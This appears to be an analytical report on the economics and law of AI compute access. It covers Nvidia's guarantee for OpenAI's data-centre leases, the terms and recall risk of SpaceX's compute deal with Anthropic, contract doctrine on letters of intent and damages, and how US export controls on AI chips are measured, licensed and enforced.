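In the filing, Nvidia described its promise as "multiple residual value guaranties", according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will still be worth a set amount. Dina (2026) described the steps in *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a building at $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion and OpenAI would owe it that amount.

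Nvidia's guarantee gives OpenAI no cash. It helps SB Energy borrow, and it protects SB Energy and its lenders if OpenAI fails. The $135 billion total of the guarantee and the share purchase therefore overstates how far Nvidia has honoured the letter of intent. OpenAI gets a lease on a very large site, which will open in phases from 2028, according to NVIDIA (2026). Under the September 2025 plan, the first gigawatt would have been running well before then.

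OpenAI seems to have avoided a visible shortage after the change, probably because it had signed deals with AMD and Amazon in the meantime. A developer that had ordered buildings and power in the expectation of Nvidia's instalments would have had to find $70 billion elsewhere.

### When a letter of intent binds

American courts decide whether a document is binding by looking at what the parties agreed, not at its title. Many follow a distinction that a federal judge in New York drew in 1987, in *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune*. A preliminary agreement that settles every important point and lacks only the formal paperwork binds the parties to the deal. One that leaves points open but commits the parties to negotiate them in good faith binds them to negotiate. Many letters of intent create neither obligation.

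*SIGA v. PharmAthene*, a Delaware case between two American drug developers, shows how much a duty to negotiate can be worth. In 2006 the companies drew up a term sheet, marked "Non Binding Terms", for a licence to SIGA's smallpox drug. They then planned a merger instead. In the merger and loan agreements, they promised to negotiate a licence in good faith on the terms of that sheet if the merger failed. The merger failed after the drug had made good progress, and SIGA demanded $100 million up front, compared with $6 million in the term sheet.

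The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith. Because the two companies would otherwise have reached a deal, PharmAthene could claim its lost profit as well as its costs. In 2015 the court upheld an award of $113 million before interest. SIGA had entered bankruptcy by then and finished paying in 2016, ten years after the merger collapsed.

PharmAthene won because the binding merger and loan agreements referred to the non-binding term sheet. Nothing public suggests that Nvidia and OpenAI signed anything similar. Even if they had, a duty to negotiate in good faith would not have forced Nvidia to invest. Nvidia could have honestly refused if it doubted OpenAI's finances, and OpenAI would have had to prove that they would have reached a deal if Nvidia had not acted in bad faith.

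Developers have even less protection under English law, which matters if they deal with hosts in London. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal force.

### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX is much firmer than a letter of intent, because SpaceX delivers chips and Anthropic pays for them. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, but gave no price or end date. SpaceX disclosed the terms two weeks later in the prospectus for its share offering (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II, with a lower fee for the first two months. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

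Headlines such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the deal's full value. On 28 May SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, described it on X as a 180-day lease. According to CNA, he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and that, if compute became very tight, "we might need it back at some point". He also promised Anthropic a reasonable off-ramp.

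Campbell reports in *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that SpaceX later added the missing detail to its prospectus. The final version, dated 12 June, set an initial period of three months, after which either side could give 90 days' notice. That adds up to about 180 days, so SpaceX could count on at most $7.5 billion of the $45 billion.

SpaceX's letter to the SEC is better evidence than Musk's posts, because misleading the regulator has legal consequences. A company offering shares must normally file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and SEC staff asked why SpaceX had not filed the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them. It said it could easily rent the capacity to other customers because of the shortage, or use it for its own models, and that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" (quoted in Cape Fear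 Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

The two companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the earliest date either can leave it. Anthropic disclosed the new terms in its own prospectus on 26 October.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic could pay in total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
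| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic's prospectus gives only the months in which the initial periods end. If SpaceX gave notice as early as possible, Anthropic would lose the first part of its capacity between the start of April and the start of May 2027, and the second between the end of May and the end of June.

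In November a user on X shared what he described as a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the summary, Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX would not run beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but nobody has reported a cancellation notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

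SpaceX may be less eager to recover Colossus 1 than Musk's remark suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's account that SpaceX had trouble using the site for its own model, Grok, because the network was ageing, the building held several generations of chips, and the links to two other campuses more than ten miles away were too slow. Colossus II, by contrast, has newer chips of a single generation, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 there in May, so Anthropic's share of that site is the part SpaceX is most likely to want back.

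### What a recall would cost

A simple formula gives the size of the loss if a host ends a contract:

Shortfall = capacity at risk × (time to replace it − notice period)

If the developer can replace the chips within the notice period, the shortfall is zero. Otherwise, it is the number of missing H100-equivalents multiplied by the months without them, measured in H100e-months.

Colossus 1 has the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100 chips. Anthropic now rents more than that from SpaceX, so the figures below understate its exposure. They are based on a three-month notice period.

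| Time to replace | Basis | Shortfall (million H100e-months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Another host has idle chips | 0 |
| 9 months | SpaceX's own time to open a data centre, according to Musk | 1.8 |
| 15 months | Middle of the 12–18 months ahead that Anthropic usually orders | 3.6 |
| 30 months | Musk's figure for SpaceX's competitors | 8.1 |

Musk gave his two figures at an investment conference in November, and he had an interest in making SpaceX look fast. Anthropic's ordering time is probably the most useful of the four figures. A shortfall of 3.6 million H100e-months equals the loss of Colossus 1 for a year, or about three months of Anthropic's total compute use at the end of 2025. A twelve-month notice period would cut the shortfall to 0.9 million.

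As of early December 2026, Anthropic has more warning than the contract's 90 days because the initial periods have not ended. SpaceX cannot remove any capacity for about four months, and it cannot remove some of it for six or seven. This extra protection shrinks daily and will be gone by the end of March unless the companies extend the initial periods again.

The formula gives a larger shortfall once it accounts for why hosts recall their chips. If replacement takes 3 months in a slack market and 18 months in a tight one, and each is equally likely, the average is 10.5 months and the shortfall is 2.25 million H100e-months. But a host has little reason to take its chips back when demand is low. If it recalls them only in a tight market, when replacement takes 18 months, the shortfall doubles to 4.5 million. A developer that plans with typical delivery times will therefore underestimate its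 risk.

The shortfall would halve if the replacement chips arrived steadily from the day the old ones left, instead of all at the end. Musk's promised off-ramp would also reduce it if SpaceX withdrew the chips gradually.

The developer can also order replacements before it receives any notice. Anthropic already has large deliveries due in 2027 from Google, AMD and Nscale, but it ordered them to expand its capacity. If it used them to replace SpaceX's chips, it would keep its current customers but have less capacity for new ones and for training its next models.

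### The case for relying on it

Companies did business on promises they could not enforce long before the AI boom. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers, mostly about manufacturing in Wisconsin. Purchasing agents told him they expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid the seller's main expenses, such as scrapped steel, and sales staff said they often had to accept this. Companies rarely sued each other. They settled disputes by telephone because both sides wanted the next order and a good reputation in the trade.

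Anthropic's experience with SpaceX has so far followed this pattern. Either side could have given notice in August, but they signed a larger deal with a later exit date. SpaceX also has a strong reason to keep its compute customers. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk has warned that renting out the chips might pay better than using them to develop new AI.

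Reputation should restrain SpaceX too. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has similar exit terms. If SpaceX left Anthropic without compute, these customers would have reason to look for other suppliers or pay less. *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is 'Clear AI Leader'* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Musk promised in July never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly".

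A short contract also benefits the renter. If prices fall or better chips arrive, Anthropic can leave SpaceX with 90 days' notice, which it cannot do with Google or Amazon. A short contract may also be the only kind available. SpaceX wanted one, and Anthropic needed chips within weeks, while a new data centre would have taken a year or more. Even if SpaceX ended the contract at the first opportunity, Anthropic would have had about a year of compute that it could not otherwise have used.

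SpaceX's reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer are weakest when chips are scarce. SpaceX needs revenue, but it told the SEC that other customers would gladly take Anthropic's place, and in a shortage it could rent the chips to someone who pays more. SpaceX will want to keep Anthropic when customers are scarce, but Anthropic could then find chips elsewhere.

Goodwill was not always enough for the companies Macaulay studied. They planned in more detail when a failure could cause serious damage, and their disputes were more likely to reach court when the relationship was already over. By December 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic had been dealing with each other for only seven months. Compute was scarce and the fees kept rising during that time, and neither company had yet had to make a sacrifice to keep its word.

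### Hold-up and rivalry

A buyer can choose among several suppliers before it signs a contract, but switching becomes expensive once it has adapted its business to one of them. The supplier can then demand better terms, because the buyer will accept almost any increase smaller than the cost of leaving. Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Williamson argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that companies protect themselves by signing long contracts, buying the supplier, or arranging matters so that both sides lose if either walks away.

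Anthropic depends on SpaceX mainly because it has sold services that need the chips now, and other hosts need months to supply as many. Special equipment matters little, since Anthropic can run Claude on Nvidia GPUs anywhere. SpaceX depends on Anthropic far less. Musk has boasted that SpaceX gets $50 billion a year from investments of $35 billion. Anthropic's and Google's fees come to about $48 billion a year at full capacity, which roughly supports the $50 billion figure. If the $35 billion figure is also right, the fees repay the investment in less than nine months, before running costs, so SpaceX can afford to let a customer go.

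On a podcast in November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data centres became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel its contract with Anthropic and offer it again at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk answered that the cancellation clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue will fall if compute becomes plentiful, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. In June he had written that the deal might continue at a lower, equal or higher price, or end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

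Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much more it could pay for compute. Compute took 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, so each dollar of compute supported about $1.70 of sales on average and would lose money if the price tripled. But chips that serve paying customers earn far more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, or nearly $7 for each dollar. It would keep those chips even at three times the price and probably cut research to pay for them.

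Anthropic may already be paying more for compute because it is scarce. SpaceX received about $5 billion from its unnamed customer in the third quarter, which is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute that quarter and about as much as Anthropic paid for expensive short-term capacity. If the customer is Anthropic, SpaceX probably supplied most of the short-term capacity. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's chips would then likely be smaller than its share of the spending, because these chips cost more.

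How long SpaceX could charge a very high price depends on how fast Anthropic's other orders arrive. A customer that pays triple for six months will move as much work as it can to its other hosts and will not come back. SpaceX would have to weigh a few very profitable months against years of ordinary rent. Musk has said that SpaceX might want the chips for itself, which suggests that those years are worth less to SpaceX than to a pure cloud company.

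SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. Most hosts would only lose business by cancelling a good customer, but SpaceX would also slow down a rival to Grok, which gives it a reason to cancel even when the rent is high. Musk's attitude has changed quickly before. In February 2026 he called Anthropic's models "misanthropic and evil", and by July he was praising the company as the leader in AI. He may well mean his July promise, but Anthropic could not enforce it, and "badly" is open to wide interpretation.

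### What a binding contract adds

A firm contract would not guarantee chips either. When a supplier breaks a contract, American courts usually award money, and they order the supplier to fulfill the contract only when money is an inadequate substitute. A developer that receives the money years later has still gone without the chips it needed to train its models and keep its customers.

The prospect of paying damages can still keep a supplier from leaving, unless the contract caps them too low. Suppose a host's liability is capped at twelve months of fees, as in Amazon's standard agreement, and another customer offers 50% more. If two years remain on the contract, the host would gain twelve months' worth of fees by switching, which equals the most it could owe. If three years remain, it would gain eighteen months' worth, more than it could owe. Courts sometimes enforce such caps even when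 the breach is deliberate. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), New York's highest court applied one to a software supplier that had abandoned a contract in its own financial interest.

In a severe shortage, courts have sometimes ordered suppliers to deliver. During the oil crisis of 1974, Gulf Oil told Eastern Air Lines to accept a higher price for jet fuel or lose its supply within 15 days. Eastern sued, and in 1975 a federal court in Florida ordered Gulf to keep supplying fuel on the contract's terms. Eastern could win because Gulf had promised to supply it for a fixed period that had not ended. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, SpaceX could make a similar demand with 90 days' notice, and a court would have no promise to enforce after the notice ran out.

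## How US export controls decide who may buy AI chips

The US government can change who may buy AI chips without the notice period that a host must observe before ending a contract. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released a rule requiring licences for AI chips sent to five more countries. It took effect three days later, with a 30-day exemption only for some shipments already on their way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress has exempted BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before changing such rules, so sellers and buyers cannot count on a warning.

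US export controls affect American developers mainly when they, or the companies that host their computing, want to build data centers abroad. The controls largely determine which chips Chinese developers can buy and how many.

### From chip to licence

The seller must apply for any required licence and breaks the law if it ships without one. Nvidia must therefore check each sale against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods that may need a licence. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers servers that contain them.

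Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain other countries that raise national security or missile concerns, including the Gulf states. The most powerful chips need a licence for nearly all of these countries and, since November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Europe usually don't need a licence.

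Sellers also need a licence to supply AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates, so Alibaba could not avoid the rule by taking delivery in Tokyo. The rule dates from November 2023. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS restated it in guidance on 31 May 2026 because it had stopped enforcing other parts of its rules and exporters might have assumed that this part had lapsed too. Separately, BIS keeps an Entity List of named organisations, such as Huawei, and sellers need a licence to supply them with almost any American technology.

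BIS and other departments then decide on the application under a published review policy, which may be a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show an exceptional reason. In a case-by-case review they weigh each sale individually, and the applicant has a real chance of approval. A seller that receives a licence may still choose not to ship.

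Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without entering the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's plants use machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the rule covers the AI chips they make even when neither the designer nor the buyer is American. The November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach.

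A Chinese company could still use a front company to order AI chips under a false description. To prevent this, BIS requires foundries to presume that any processor made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS trusts vouches for the chip's speed, or if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion). Designers from most allied countries and Taiwan can still qualify as trusted while BIS considers their applications, but those from other countries, notably Israel, now need individual approval first, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). TSMC may therefore be unable to ship AI chips designed by an Israeli start-up until BIS has approved the start-up.

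### How the rule measures a chip

The control list does not name Nvidia's products. It sets thresholds for two measures, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives in full. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically do each second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's datasheet. Total processing performance (TPP) is that speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip is multiplying. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does 1,979 trillion, which gives almost the same TPP. Including the bit length stops a maker from lowering a chip's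 score by quoting its speed on longer numbers.

The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies, in square millimetres

Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. The density threshold covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful one. A chip with a quarter of an H100's silicon would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main threshold of 4,800, but its density would still be about 19.

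| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips that are not meant for data centres, such as those in gaming PCs, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. For the data-centre chips that matter most to developers, the formulas give these results:

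| Chip | Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every threshold |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 40,000 | About 1,600 | About 25 | 3A090.a |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the export limits. Its TPP is 32 points below the lowest threshold for a chip of its density. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have needed a licence.

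TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor, although its memory is larger and faster. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which matters a great deal when a model writes replies, so it was good for serving users but weak for training. Matching the TPP of one H100 would take seven H20s, so a cluster of H20s would need many more chips, links and servers for the same training run.

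### How the rules changed

The controls began in October 2022 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. BIS justified them by citing China's use of advanced technology to modernise its armed forces. At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower links to other chips.

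In October 2023 BIS dropped its test for the speed of links between chips and added one for performance density, which brought the H800 under the controls. The same changes extended the controls to the Middle East and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.

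In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could import. It also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the announcement was made by press release, and Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the government's auditor whether the release was itself a rule that should have gone to Congress. The diffusion rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters had to work out for themselves which parts still applied.

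The H20's status changed even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, although the H20 was below every published threshold. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, so designing a chip to comply with the published limits does not guarantee that it can be exported freely. In July the administration reversed itself, and in August it began to issue licences. It expected 15% of the revenue in return, but published no rule requiring this.

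By then Beijing had changed its position too, within five months of Washington closing the Chinese market to the H20. In August Chinese regulators steered state-backed buyers away from the chip, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell its equivalent, the MI325X, if the US government received 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a duty on imports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, makes the duty workable by offering case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License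 Review Policy for Exports* (2026), shipments directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips from TSMC to the United States, pay the duty, have an independent laboratory test a sample and then export them to China.

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, which suggests that BIS chose the limits to fit these two chips. Blackwell has almost twice the TPP limit.

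Sellers must certify that their exports to China will not delay any American order for their advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from American customers. They must also show that, for each product, the computing power they send to China is at most half of what they have shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s for use in the United States, it could export one million to China. This largely ends the practice of designing special chips for China, because a product with no American sales would have a limit of zero.

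Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and may not use the chips for military purposes or give military users remote access to them. If a buyer rents out the chips, the seller must name the remote customers in China and several other countries. Customers who train a model on rented chips may not share its parameters with anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees.

The condition on American orders is the hardest to check. Epoch AI built its model of chip components partly to test it, according to its *AI chip components documentation*. BIS approved 879,000 chips for China in six months, according to the committee figures below. At 141 gigabytes each, that many H200s would contain about 124 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, roughly 5% of the world's 2025 supply and enough for 430,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. When memory is scarce, Nvidia probably could not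 make that many new H200s without delaying an American customer. It could more easily meet the condition with chips already in stock.

### Approved and delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of normally confidential licensing data. Chinese companies had sought 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

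All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military ties. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that they received over 30% of the approved chips. The Commerce Department answered that its rule had added security requirements. The dispute is partly about which definition of a military company should count, since the Pentagon and BIS use different ones and a firm on the Pentagon's list can still pass BIS's test.

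Nvidia and AMD delivered very few of the 879,000 chips. The full number would have nearly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which was about a million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Reuters found in May that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s and none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* reported that Nvidia said in November it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. The buyers could not insist on delivery because the licences belonged to the seller.

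### What the rules permit in December 2026

| Buyer | H200 and less powerful chips | Blackwell and later chips |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, unless Chinese-owned | No licence | No licence |
| American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No licence if the seller reports the sale | Same |
| Other companies in those five countries | Licence | Licence |
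| Companies in the United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless every party has prior approval | Same |
| Companies in Saudi Arabia and most other countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Licence | Licence |
| Companies in China | Licence, case-by-case review | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

Sellers also need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a requirement BIS added in November.

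Oddly, the policies in the last two rows give Tencent a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Osaka. This is because the January rule permits exports from the United States to China in exchange for a duty, testing and disclosure, but leaves the older policy for Chinese companies abroad unchanged.

The exemption for American companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil matters most to frontier developers. It lets Microsoft or Amazon keep installing chips in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a local host has to apply for a license. This gives developers a reason to choose an American host in the region, which narrows their choice to companies that compete with them.

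### Memory and chipmaking tools

China could get around the chip controls by making its own AI chips, so the United States also restricts what Chinese chipmakers need. Since December 2024, exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China has required a licence if the memory moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to SK Hynix and Samsung. The requirement does not apply separately to a stack packaged with a processor, because BIS judges the finished chip by its processor.

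BIS published the memory rule in early December and gave sellers until the end of the month to comply, so Samsung had time to make very large shipments to China that month. Stocks of this size can supply Chinese chip production long after a control takes effect, which delays the control's results.

To restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, the United States depends on two allies, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, where Tokyo Electron is based. BIS restricted American companies' sales of tools to advanced Chinese chip plants in October 2022 and tightened those limits a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). If Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling, those plants could have bought many of the same kinds of tools from them.

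The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which use the older deep ultraviolet technology, and Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) aligned the US list with those of its partners, and the Netherlands took over licensing of some older immersion machines that the United States had been controlling directly.

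BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (December 2024) extended US jurisdiction to many foreign tools that contain American technology, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls. An ally can therefore avoid US jurisdiction over these tools by writing its own rules, as long as Washington finds them strict enough. These controls cover new machines better than those already in Chinese plants. The plants can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, though this costs more and causes more defects.

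### Access by agreement in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money and energy for large data centres, but they need American licences to get the chips. They have sought them through agreements between governments, offering investment and security guarantees in return.

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI and its partners planned to use a one-gigawatt section of it, called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia promised the state-backed company Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

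The licences came more slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's allowance is 7% of the annual number reported for the UAE. It would fill less than a tenth of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which would take about 478,000 such chips.

| | Promised | Licensed |
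|---|---|---|
| UAE | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 (November 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand chips over five years | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain (November 2025) |

Microsoft got export licences for the UAE in its own name, partly because it could promise Washington that an American company would run the data centres. In November 2025 it said it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, under licences from the Biden administration, and new licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these would equal about 26,000 H100s, less than a tenth of xAI's Colossus 1.

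Since then the UAE has gained easier access to US chips than Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it was easing controls on the UAE, according to BIS, and the November rule lets preapproved companies trade chips there without individual licences. Saudi Arabia is still in a group of countries whose buyers generally need licences.

OpenAI depends on more parties for a data centre in Abu Dhabi than for one in Texas. The US government can block the chip shipments, and the Emirati government controls the site and its power. Preapproval removes a delay, but OpenAI still depends on US approval because BIS can withdraw it by changing the rule again.

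### Do the controls work?

The controls are meant to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, and they have probably achieved that narrow aim. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, according to the German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). The estimate seems to include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI alone had about that much computing power at the end of 2025, and Broadcom shipped more than that in a single quarter of 2026.

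The licence applications suggest that supply is the main cause of the gap, though a gap can have other causes, such as lower spending by Chinese technology companies. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million chips in six months, three times what they owned. They may have asked for more than they needed, as TSMC's customers do when they expect to receive less, but even half that number would have more than doubled their stock. In late 2025 Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters that training leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia's chips.

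Evidence from the models is harder to interpret. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, and V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Critics of the controls took this as proof that China could do without a large supply of chips. Supporters point out that DeepSeek bought the H800s legally before BIS restricted them in October 2023, and that American developers can use the same efficient methods on far larger clusters. A 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, lends the supporters some support. He said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

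*Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites an ABC News report that several Chinese developers are stretching the time between model releases from six months to a year or more. The article attributes this to the November rule, which was then less than three weeks old. The decision to space out releases probably reflects a longer shortage, so it shows the effect of the controls as a whole better than the effect of the latest rule.

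Export controls cost American companies less when chips are scarce. China brought Nvidia about $17 billion in its 2025 financial year, 13% of its revenue, and by late 2025 Nvidia had lost its whole share of the Chinese market. It lost money on the H20s it had already made, since few other customers wanted them. But Nvidia cannot get enough wafers, packaging or memory to meet demand elsewhere, so it can usually make chips for other customers instead of for China. If demand for AI chips falls, the lost market will cost it much more.

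Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and Huawei has moved up the release of its next one to early 2027. Opponents say that selling China a slightly older chip keeps its developers dependent on Nvidia's software and takes customers from Huawei. Officials used a version of this argument to support selling the H200. Kessler said in a BIS press release that selling it under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

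Beijing's behaviour counts against the argument that selling American chips to China would slow its chipmakers. The government set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and told state-backed buyers to avoid the H20 just after Washington allowed its sale again. When H200 sales opened, regulators considered letting companies import the chip only if they also bought Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware. A government that limits its own companies' purchases will probably keep paying for domestic chips whatever the United States sells. American sales would then add to China's computing power without doing much to slow its chipmakers. The controls on tools and memory matter more for that purpose, because they limit how many chips those makers can produce.

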